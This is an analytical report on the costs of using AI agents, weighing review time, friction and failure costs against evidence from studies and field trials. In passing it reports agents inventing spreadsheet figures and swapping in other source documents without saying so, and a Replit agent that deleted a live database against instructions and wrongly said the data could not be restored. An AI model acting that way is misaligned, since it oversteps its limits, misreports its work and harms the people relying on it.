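Researchers often compare models by what it costs to get one correct answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer takes four attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is 40 cents. The definition assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody knows, at no cost, when one has succeeded.

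Leaving out the cost of review can reverse a comparison between models. In GDPval, a draft cost about 7 cents with GPT-4o and 76 cents with GPT-5. Dividing by each model's win rate gives its cost-of-pass, the average cost of getting one winning draft, which is $0.56 for GPT-4o and $1.95 for GPT-5. Adding the $86 review to each attempt raises these figures to about $689 and $222. A person would do the job for $361, so GPT-5 is worth using and GPT-4o isn't.

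Erol and colleagues demonstrate the weakness themselves with a small model that they told to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they calculated its cost at about $0.0002 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. The $8.07 includes paying human experts for questions the model could not solve economically. The random guesser is still useless, because nobody can tell which of its answers are right without working out the question.

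Erol and colleagues also tried the method on 16 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench tests. Paying a person cost $2.06 per task, and using GPT-4o wherever it was cheaper brought the average down to $1.22. At the same wage, about two and a half minutes of checking per task would cancel the saving. They say checking costs can be added to their measure, but they leave them out of their main results.

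Cost-of-pass makes sense where a computer can check the answer, such as when a programmer runs tests on generated code. But it leaves out the harm done when somebody uses a wrong answer, so Grok 4.5 would rank above Fable 5 in the InfraBench runs however much harm a failure did.

### Letting the reviewer miss some errors

GDPval's formula assumes that the expert notices every bad draft. That assumption matters in the invoice example. Suppose the accountant spends 4 minutes checking each of the agent's memos before it goes out, and uses the chat assistant to redo any dispute where they find the memo is wrong. The agent and the check together cost $7.50 per dispute. A redo costs $22.00, the average cost of handling a dispute with the chat assistant, including its failures. A wrong memo that gets past the check costs $100, as before.

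| Share of wrong memos caught | Minimum success rate for the agent | Cost per dispute at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.1% | $11.90 |
| 75% | 65.1% | $15.80 |
| 50% | 76.2% | $19.70 |
| 0% | 85.5% | $27.50 |

Without a check, the agent needed a success rate of at least 81.5%. A perfect 4-minute check lowers that minimum to about 34%, but a check that misses a quarter of the wrong memos lowers it only to 65%. A check that catches nothing raises the minimum above 81.5%, because it still takes the accountant 4 minutes. The table also assumes that the accountant never rejects a correct memo. Doing so would add the time for an unnecessary redo.

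*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined the results of 20 studies of warning systems and other diagnostic aids, and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. This doesn't conflict with GDPval's 28%, because an alarm that is right half the time may be no better than a coin toss, whereas an AI system that writes an acceptable draft half the time saves half the work if the expert can tell which drafts are acceptable. The 70% is also an average over particular experiments. In the invoice table, the minimum ranges from 34% to 86% for the same agent and task, depending only on how well the accountant checks.

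### How long should a check take?

A longer check catches more errors but takes more time. Lijo's model of this trade-off treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the average time needed to find it is κ (the Greek letter kappa). After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found it is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

A checker who spends κ minutes therefore finds 63% of errors, and one who spends twice as long finds 86%. Each error found takes r minutes to repair, and each error missed takes up c minutes later, often of somebody else's time. Lijo writes R for the repair time, but this report uses r to avoid confusion with the success rate.

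Let q be the share of drafts with an error. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − r minutes. Checking is worth starting only if the expected saving is more than the minute it takes, which means that q has to be above:

q† = κ / (c − r)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if it escapes. The model's work needs checking only if its error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

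When the error rate q is above the cutoff q†, the best length for a check is κ × ln(q/q†). That is about 12 minutes at a 10% error rate and less than one minute at 1%. The time saved depends on how many times smaller the error rate becomes, so every tenfold reduction saves the same 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as the error rate stays above the cutoff.

If a person checks each draft for the best length of time, a better model shortens the checking but doesn't improve the finished work until the model is good enough to go unchecked. The person stops when another minute of checking would no longer be worth the time. At that point, 0.85% of drafts still contain an undetected error, whether the model's error rate before checking was 2% or 20%.

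The invoice office can make the same calculation. Suppose the accountant needs 4 minutes on average to find an error in a memo. If a redo costs $22, an escaped error costs $100 and each minute of checking costs $1, the cutoff is 4/(100 − 22), or 5.1%. The agent gets 20% of disputes wrong, so the accountant should check each memo for about 5.4 minutes. This catches roughly three-quarters of the wrong memos and brings the total cost to $17.34 per dispute. The agent was too unreliable to use unchecked, but with checking it is cheaper than the chat assistant, which costs $22.00 per dispute.

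The exact length of the check matters little here, since stopping after 4 minutes would cost only 30 cents more. If the agent's error rate fell to 10%, the best check would take 2.7 minutes, and 5.1% of disputes would still go out with an undetected agent error.

Lijo assumes that errors stay equally hard to find throughout a check, that each draft has at most one error that matters, and that repairs always work. If errors become easier or harder to find, checking time no longer follows the logarithm and the share of escaped errors no longer stays fixed. No study has yet tested the prediction that better models leave the quality of checked work unchanged, and it applies only to people who know the error rate and bear the full consequences of the errors they miss.

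### What it takes to stop checking

An office has to check an agent's work to find out whether its error rate is below the cutoff, q†. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many drafts the office must check. If the true error rate were exactly q†, the chance of k correct drafts in a row would be (1 − q†)^k, which falls below 5% when k is about 3/q†. With a cutoff of 0.85%, the office must carefully check 352 drafts of the same kind of work, and find them all correct, before it can be 95% confident that checking is unnecessary.

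The invoice office has a higher cutoff, so about 57 correct memos in a row would be enough. But an agent with a true error rate of 4%, which is low enough to go unchecked, would have only about a one-in-ten chance of passing this test. To avoid rejecting such an agent by bad luck, the office would have to check many more memos and allow a few errors.

An office that skips this step has to guess the error rate, and Lijo shows that trusting too much is worse than trusting too little. In the 600-minute example, with an error rate well above the cutoff, a person who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the escaped errors are included. A person who believes it is ten times too high wastes about 7 minutes on unnecessary checking. Trusting too much is also harder to notice, because it looks like higher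 productivity on a timesheet.

Finding and correcting an AI's errors can use up the time it saves. In one experiment, management consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Lijo puts the break-even point at about 47 minutes per wrong answer, so GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if the firm could find and correct a wrong answer in less time than that. The experiment can't show whether the consultants trusted the model too much or had little reason to check.

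### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI system that reviewed another AI system's work. The drafts were one-page briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' financial reports. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the true figures one at a time. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and the loss from an error reaching the client at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

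In the part of the experiment where the reviewer knew the true error rate, it almost always checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, just over half checked every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. Lijo's formula predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. The reviewer seems to have compared only a full check with no check, even though a single lookup would have caught about a third of the planted errors.

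The other main test used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told this rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went to the client with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes to errors.

The reviewer missed errors because it didn't look for them. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Adding a warning to the instructions that the 3% was unverified made little difference. In most reviews, the reviewer repeated the warning and then checked nothing.

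The experiment used one reviewer model and gave it the costs in its instructions, so the results may mainly show that the model does the arithmetic it is given. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Lijo had planned to compare the two, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. The results aren't evidence of how people check work, but they are relevant to an office that plans to save review time by having a second AI system check the first, because the second system may rely on whatever success rate the vendor's documentation states.

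For that office, the 140 correct briefs may be the more useful result. They indicate with 95% confidence that the drafting model's error rate is below 2.1%, and a full check becomes worthwhile only at 4.5%. In a separate comparison on 20 sets of reports, drafting with a small model and reviewing every line cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model do the job alone, and neither method's final output contained errors.

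### Why small differences in checking skill matter

Huang and colleagues model workers who choose whether to do a task themselves, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. In their model, two workers with almost the same skills can make completely different choices.

This is because each additional task handed over brings the worker the same gain or loss. The worker hands over every task if the gain is even slightly positive, and none if it is slightly negative. Better checking skills raise the gain because the worker catches more of the AI system's errors for the same effort. Once the worker is skilled enough for the gain to become positive, they switch from handing over nothing to handing over everything.

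In the illustrative example introduced earlier, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI system gets 65% right. If doing a task by hand takes 1.0 units of effort, a worker with a checking skill of 0.35, on the model's scale from 0 to 1, does everything by hand. A worker at 0.36 hands everything to the AI system and puts a good deal of effort into checking, but still catches only about 35% of its errors. The second worker's success rate is about 74%, slightly below the 75% that either worker achieves by hand. The small improvement in checking skill therefore makes the finished work slightly worse, which leaves the employer slightly worse off, while the worker is better off because of the effort saved.

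Workers whose burden from manual effort is above the cutoff of 1.4 calculated earlier hand the task over even if they can't check it. As these workers get better at checking, the change is less sudden, with checking effort rising from zero.

A more accurate AI system can also lower the quality of the work, which an employer who looked only at its test scores would not expect. Suppose the system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and consider a worker with a manual cost of 1.0 who is very poor at checking. At 65%, handing over a task left the worker 0.4 worse off than doing it by hand, but at 70% it leaves the worker 0.3 better off. The worker, who gets 75% of tasks right by hand, therefore starts handing them over and passes on the AI system's work, which is right only 70% of the time.

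Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. A reading counted as correct if it matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician was correct on 44.7% when working alone and 39.5% with the AI system's help, though the help cut the clinician's time by about a third. The AI system alone was correct on 36.8%. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI system's errors and would do better to work alone.

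The difference between 44.7% and 39.5% is only two cases, so this example shows how to use the model but doesn't test it. Taken at face value, the figures imply that using the AI system is worthwhile only if an extra wrong reading is less bad than losing the time needed for about six manual readings, a trade few hospitals would accept.

The sharp switch comes partly from the model's assumptions. If handing over work gets harder as a worker hands over more of it, some workers will hand over only part, and the change is smoother. Under such changes to the assumptions, workers who overestimate the AI system still hand over too much, and time limits can still lead them to check less.

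An employer who can see how much workers check their work can reward checking directly. In the model, this leads more workers to check what they hand over and reduces the number whose work gets worse, although the effect varies with their skills. In the invoice office, the accountant would get credit for time spent checking memos as well as for the number of disputes closed.

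## What do time, friction and failures cost in practice?

The invoice example uses invented prices of $1 per minute, $0.50 per application switch and $100 per average failure. Researchers have measured some of these costs in real work, but they have mostly compared people who use AI with people who don't, or human workers with agents working alone. The formula needs K, the difference in handling cost between an agent and a chat assistant, which these studies provide only indirectly.

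### How fast agents are on their own

Agents look fastest when nobody has to check their work. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues had three freelancers and four agents do each of 16 computer tasks, ranging from checking attendance records to designing a logo. On tasks that both a person and an agent completed correctly, the agents took 88.3% less time.

The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task with one model (96% less) and $2.39 with another (90% less).

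But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Some of the failures were hard to spot. When one agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, it filled the spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers and didn't say so. Another couldn't read the company reports it had been given, so it used different ones from the web.

If the gaps in success rate are in percentage points, OpenHands costs $22 to $24 less per task than a freelancer but fails on 33 to 50 more tasks per hundred. Using it unchecked is therefore cheaper only if the average failure costs less than a break-even amount of roughly $45 to $73. Paying a freelancer $25 to redo a failed task would fall below that amount, but someone would first have to notice the failure.

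The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded sessions involved AI. Those who used it for a single step, such as getting ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results.

This is the study's closest equivalent to a comparison between a chat assistant and an agent, and it suggests that K is positive. Alpay and Alpay's simulation also assumed that the agent takes up more time. But a quarter of 48 sessions is only 12, and three-quarters of those used AI for single steps, so the slowdown is based on about three sessions. Wang, Shao and colleagues also point out that the people who handed everything over tended to have less expertise in the task, which could have slowed them down anyway.

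Splitting the steps between a person and an agent worked better in one demonstration. The agent, Manus, had failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the right files. When a person found the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has timed programmers in two randomised trials. The first ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on 246 issues in open-source projects they already knew. METR randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid the use of AI. METR (2026) reports in an update that issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

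The developers had expected AI to save them time, but according to Lijo, they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. This is a good reason to be careful with people's own estimates of how much time AI saves.

The size of the slowdown depends on the type of average. METR's method measures proportional changes, so a ten-minute issue that takes twenty minutes counts as much as a ten-hour issue that takes twenty hours. Lijo re-analysed the same data and found that average time per issue rose by 24%. K is a difference in average cost, so 24% fits the formula better, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.4% to 53%.

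Neither average shows how often AI saved time. Nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, so the share of issues where it did could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning group and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new group, so both include zero.

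METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason, and one avoided any issue that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

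METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That claim is stronger than the intervals support, though it may well be correct. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall saving at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on context.

Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and the developer's time costs $60 an hour. The early-2025 slowdown of 24% would add $14.40, while the later saving of 18% would subtract $10.80. An office that measured its handling costs in early 2025 could therefore have the wrong sign for K by 2026. But neither trial separates chat assistants from agents, so an office can't take its own K from either one.

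### The person's time and the machine's time

Once an agent can run unattended, the time it takes to finish the work and the time a person spends on it must be counted separately. If the person waits, each minute the agent runs uses a minute of their paid time. They can do other work in the meantime, and then they spend only the money for computing and the effort it takes to return to the task.

The time a person spends waiting can decide which agent is cheaper. *AgentTime* (2026) reports preliminary results for agents that had to rebuild existing programs. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and its programs passed 65.1% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and its programs passed 60.5%. If a person's time is worth $1 a minute, sitting and waiting for the slower agent would cost $67.50 more, but someone with other work to do might hardly notice the difference. Slower agents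 also aren't always more successful. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* found that the agents OpenClaw and NanoBot each fully completed 26% of a set of tasks, although OpenClaw typically took about three times as long.

Many waits are too short to use for anything else. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it needs the person again. The person will probably just watch the screen during that time. The longest 0.1% of its working periods grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, which is long enough to answer emails.

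In a separate note, METR (2026) tried to measure only the person's time, using 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the same successful results without AI. The estimated time was 1.5 to 13 times the counted time, depending on the person.

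METR treats these numbers as a loose upper limit on productivity gains. People use agents for the jobs agents do well, and some of those jobs wouldn't otherwise be worth doing. In one small sample, tasks the staff member would have skipped without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time saved or replaced. The counting method may also miss time people spend reading the agent's work without typing, and the language model usually estimated longer times than people did.

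The person with the largest time savings ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else. Running agents side by side could be a large part of why they save more time than a chat assistant, where the person has to carry out every step. It also makes the time saved hard to measure. Developers in METR's second trial said they struggled to record the time for a task because they worked on something else while the agent was busy.

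An agent can need much more human time for some parts of a project than for others. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), an agent wrote all the code for a study of methods that turn X-ray measurements into CT scans. It ran about 1,100 iterations using 134 hours of processor time, while people spent only hours helping to build and test the 26 methods. Preparing the scan geometry correctly was much harder and took the most human effort, because it needed many rounds of supervision. The estimate of human time is rough because it assumes 7.5 minutes for each change to the code.

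Two agents with nearly the same success rate can need very different amounts of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from the READY framework in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. For each system to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand tasks.

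Learning to use an agent takes time too. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) followed four engineers who program industrial robots as they did six kinds of task with and without an agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The agent saved time on only one task, which called for highly repetitive code.

Results improved on the second day, after the engineers had gained experience and the researchers had changed the agent's setup. On the first day, the engineers had to choose from a set of prepared commands, but they mostly didn't use them. The researchers then gave the agent automatic access to the programming manual and the task descriptions. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. The company's data had to stay on its own server, so the agent used an open model that could run there. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best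 agents available in 2026, but an office that tests any agent for a single day could still mistake the time and effort of learning to use it for the time and effort of using it.

### Customer service with a worker on call

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field experiment, conducted in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. About half the workers supervised an agent that handled standard requests, and took over when it ran into trouble. The others answered every customer themselves.

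Chats with the supervised agent were 16.8% shorter for the requests that the agent could handle. Customers were about as likely to contact the company again about the same problem within a week, but they rated the service 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale.

Chats vary widely around these averages. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that a worker handled from start to finish.

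| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.858 |
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.928 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

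A worker had to take over 65% of the chats, and those took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. All the time saved came from the 35% that the agent finished alone.

Workers did better when they stepped in early. Software usually flagged unhappy customers late in a chat, and workers then wrote fewer messages and tried less hard to find a solution. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that by then the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation.

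If a repeat contact counts as a failure, the supervised agent succeeded about as often as a worker alone and took less time, so it would be cheaper before counting its lower ratings. The average chat in the experiment lasted 462 seconds. If the agent's chats were of that length, the 16.8% time saving would be 78 seconds, or $1.29 at $1 a minute, and the agent would be worth using only if a 0.412-point drop in the rating cost the company less than that per chat. The actual saving would be smaller, because workers typically had about three chats open at once, so ending one 78 seconds sooner saves less than 78 seconds of work.

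The comparison was between a 2024 agent and a person working without one. A newer agent might finish many more chats alone, but it would also need to avoid annoying customers, who gave low ratings even when the agent handled their request as successfully as a worker would have.

### What switching and interruptions cost

Alpay and Alpay's friction score is a weighted total of switches and interruptions, both counted by software. The software counts a switch whenever the person leaves the application they are working in, and an interruption for every disruptive notification. The friction cost is the score multiplied by a price. The invoice example had no interruptions. If the accountant received two notifications at $1 each while handling a dispute with the chat assistant, the friction cost of that dispute would rise from $2 to $4.

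Alpay and Alpay also report a 12-week trial in which they randomly assigned 850 users to three versions of a tool. The versions differed in how much of the work people could do inside the software they already used.

| Share of work done inside existing software | Switches per hour | Friction score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3 | 2.45 |
| 60% | 5.1 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 0.84 |

The friction score is almost exactly 0.3 per switch in all three groups, so it adds very little to the count of switches. The scores also don't fit the paper's formula well. The formula makes friction proportional to the share of work done outside the existing software, so reducing that share from 80% to 10% should cut friction by seven-eighths. The reported score fell by only about two-thirds.

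Outsiders can't check the trial. Alpay and Alpay don't name the company, and the code in their paper uses no outside data, so it can't reproduce a result that depends on how 850 people behaved. The trial also compares levels of integration rather than chat assistants and agents. A chat assistant built into the billing system might need fewer switches than an agent that runs in its own window.

Taken at face value, the most and least integrated versions differ by 5.5 switches an hour. The trial provides no price for a switch, but at $0.50 each, the difference is worth $2.75, less than 5% of the cost of an hour's work at $1 a minute. Friction will usually matter much less than time unless each switch costs several dollars.

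The Taobao experiment provides better evidence that less switching improves work, although the gains were small. Workers had each chat open for an average of 248 seconds and spent another 213 seconds away from it, usually with several customers waiting at once. Workers who had an agent to take some of the standard requests switched away less often from the chats they still handled. Those chats became 1.8% shorter, or about 8 seconds at the average length, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Most of the benefit of reduced friction therefore went to customers the agent never dealt with, so an office that timed only the agent's own tasks would miss it.

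In an experiment that Mark, Gudith and Klocke published in 2008, people made up for interruptions by working faster. They finished interrupted tasks sooner than uninterrupted ones, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress and frustration. A formula based only on minutes would treat those interruptions as a benefit, so the weight on interruptions has to include their effect on the person as well as any lost time.

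Agents can also add friction. A developer who does other work while an agent runs has to remember the original task when the agent finishes. Alpay and Alpay's method would count this as one switch, the same as moving from an invoice to a contract while handling a single dispute. Coming back to a half-forgotten programming problem is probably much harder, so an office that runs several agents at once shouldn't weight all switches equally.

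### How serious failures are

A low success rate matters less if most failures are minor. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a professional's work in GDPval and asked other experts to rate how bad they were. The shares in the two middle rows below are approximate because they come from subtracting published figures.

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Better than the professional's work after all | 23% |
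| Acceptable, but weaker | 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic | 3% |

"Catastrophic" means harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis, an insult to a customer or advice to commit fraud. The 23% is close to the level of disagreement Patwardhan and colleagues found between experts elsewhere in the study.

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. Even if it lost all the others, at most about 18% of its drafts were unfit for use, and about 2% were catastrophic. An expert who accepted every usable draft, rather than only the winning ones, would redo far fewer jobs, and GDPval's time formula would give a speedup of about 2.2× instead of 1.12×.

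Many of the weaknesses were also easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files as images before submitting them. These longer instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Catastrophic failures contribute the most to the average cost of a failure. If a bad draft costs $361, the average price of having a professional do the job, and drafts in the top two rows cost nothing, bad drafts add $94 to that average. If a catastrophic draft costs $10,000, catastrophic drafts add another $300, for an average of $394. If a catastrophic draft costs $100,000, the average is about $3,100.

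Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their time and cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. The experts also judged drafts that nobody had used, so their ratings reflect how bad the work looked to a careful reader, not the consequences of sending it to a client.

### What it costs to put mistakes right

The most widely reported estimate of the time lost to poor AI work comes from a survey by BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. In September 2025, they asked 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", their name for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. Forty per cent said they had received some in the previous month. Dealing with each piece took an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than it would have taken if the sender had done the work without AI.

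At $1 a minute, each incident costs $111, close to the $100 failure cost in the invoice example. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that $100 is a reasonable order of magnitude for a mistake that a colleague notices and fixes.

Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers used salaries to calculate that the lost time costs $186 per employee per month, or over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, because applying it to everyone would give $22 million a year. The average across all employees is therefore about $75 a month.

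The survey relies on people's own estimates of their time, and estimates of this kind were badly wrong in METR's first trial. It also doesn't show how much of the AI-generated work was good, so an office can't use it to work out how often failures happen. And it doesn't separate work done by chat assistants from work done by agents.

Recorded times from software development are much lower. In METR's first trial, developers averaged 14.9 minutes per issue on fixes after a colleague's review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, according to Lijo. The difference could be due to chance. Unlike the workslop figure, these averages include issues that needed no fixes.

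On Taobao, a failed handover added even less time. At the average chat length, a problem the agent couldn't solve added about a minute and a half, and an unhappy customer added about three minutes. The larger harm from unhappy customers was in their ratings and repeat contacts, but the study doesn't put a monetary value on either.

All of these measurements leave out mistakes that nobody finds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that caused no visible error. Participants ran tests and looked at the results, but often didn't make the one check that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on tasks where they usually found the defect and tasks where they usually missed it. An office that measures the cost of failure by the hours its staff spend on corrections will therefore underestimate it, possibly by a lot.

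### The missing evidence on very expensive failures

Individual cases show that AI mistakes can have legal and practical consequences, but they are a poor basis for estimating an average. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. That sum doesn't cover the airline's own time on the case, the bad publicity or any other customers who received the same advice.

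The harm from an agent's mistake can also depend on luck. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. The mistake took up some time and caused a great deal of worry. It could have destroyed a business's records if there had been no working backup.

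Neither case shows how often such failures happen. GDPval gives a frequency of 3%, but not a cost. That figure comes from one model's drafts on tasks that didn't involve acting on live systems, so an office shouldn't rely on an estimate that multiplies it by the cost of a famous incident.

A short trial won't reliably show how often failures are catastrophic. Suppose 3% of failures in the invoice office are catastrophic, whether the agent or the accountant using the chat assistant causes them. The agent fails on 20% of disputes, so it would cause a catastrophe in about one of every 167 disputes. In a trial of 100 disputes, the office would have a 55% chance of seeing none. But if each catastrophe cost $10,000, the agent's extra catastrophes would cost an average of $30 per dispute, more than three times the $8.50 it saves in time and friction.

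## Do agents succeed as often as people working with chat assistants?

An agent that fails more often than a person with a chat assistant has to make up the difference in time and friction. Rearranging the threshold formula gives the saving it needs per task:

required saving = (R_chat − R_agent) × mean C_f

If an agent succeeds ten percentage points less often than a person working with a chat assistant, it has to save a tenth of the average cost of a failure on each task to break even. That is $1 when a failure costs $10 and $100 when a failure costs $1,000.

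A fair comparison needs success rates for agents and for people working with chat assistants on the same tasks, which researchers have rarely measured. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes studies of coding agents as few, with mixed results, even though coding is the kind of work that researchers have studied most. The closest comparisons have conflicting results on whether the chat assistant or the agent succeeds more often.

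### Students who programmed with both

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from April and May 2025 in which 20 students worked for 40 minutes each with GitHub Copilot and OpenHands, in random order. Copilot suggests code and answers questions in a chat panel, while OpenHands is an agent that edits files and runs programs itself. Each student did the same type of task with both tools, either analysing data from the web, adding a feature to existing software or fixing a bug.

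The students got 25% of tasks right with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. With so few students, OpenHands' true advantage could plausibly be from about 6 to 64 percentage points.

Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of a student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. OpenHands took 27.9 minutes when the time the agent spent working is included. If a student waited while the agent worked, and their time cost $1 a minute, that time would cost $2.80 more with OpenHands than with Copilot. The agent's higher success rate would be worth the extra money if a failure cost more than $8.

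All the students used Copilot regularly and none had used a coding agent before, which should have helped Copilot. But the 40-minute limit probably lowered its success rate. With Copilot, students had to set up the software themselves, and nobody finished the data-analysis tasks. Some might have finished with more time, so part of the 35-point gap is a difference in speed.

Chen and colleagues chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve, and the students checked the agent's work and told it what to fix, so the 60% also doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds alone. Three of the four authors worked at All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands.

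A larger experiment also favoured the agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a chatbot and asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 requirements. The score was the share of requirements met, so it can't be used as a success rate in the formula.

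The chatbot was also much weaker than an ordinary chat assistant. It had no access to the student's code, and its instructions limited it to general help and snippets of at most five lines. An ordinary assistant would have written whole functions for the student to paste in, so the experiment probably overstates the agent's advantage.

The agent's advantage mostly disappeared when the work continued. Balepur and colleagues then asked every student to add features to their own page with only the restricted chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did only slightly better than the others, and did worse once the analysis adjusted for their better starting code. They also scored much lower on questions about how their code worked. An office that measures success when the work is handed in would miss this drawback, which arises only if somebody has to change the work later.

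### The same request sent to a chat product and an agent

The closest field comparison comes from Perplexity, an AI company that sells a chat-style product called Search and an agent called Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), by researchers at Harvard and Perplexity, analysed 10,000 pairs of almost identical opening requests from 8,357 users. In each pair, the same person had sent one request to Search and the other to Computer between February and May 2026.

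The researchers rated users' dissatisfaction based on what they did next, such as repeating the question or reporting an error. Users showed some dissatisfaction with 16.6% of responses from Search and 10.8% of those from Computer, the agent. They showed medium or high dissatisfaction with 2.9% and 1.3%, respectively. If dissatisfaction counts as failure, the agent failed less often on both measures.

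These rates are per response, and the average session had 2.8 requests with Search and 5.3 with Computer. If the rates apply to all of those requests, the broad measure gives about 0.46 dissatisfied reactions per session with Search and 0.57 with Computer, so Computer does worse per session even though it did better per response. On the narrow measure, Computer still does slightly better, with 0.07 per session compared with 0.08 for Search.

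Satisfaction with a chat assistant's answer is also a poor measure of R_chat, because someone who gets good instructions from Search still has to carry them out and may do it badly. Users of either product who give up without typing another message aren't counted as dissatisfied.

The pairs may be unusual too. People often ask the same thing twice because the first answer disappointed them, and the study doesn't report which product they tried first. It also kept only pairs in which Computer had used a tool to take an action, like running code or creating a file, so it left out questions that a chat answer might have settled. PPC Land, a marketing news site, says the matching is sound but notes that the authors have an interest in the outcome.

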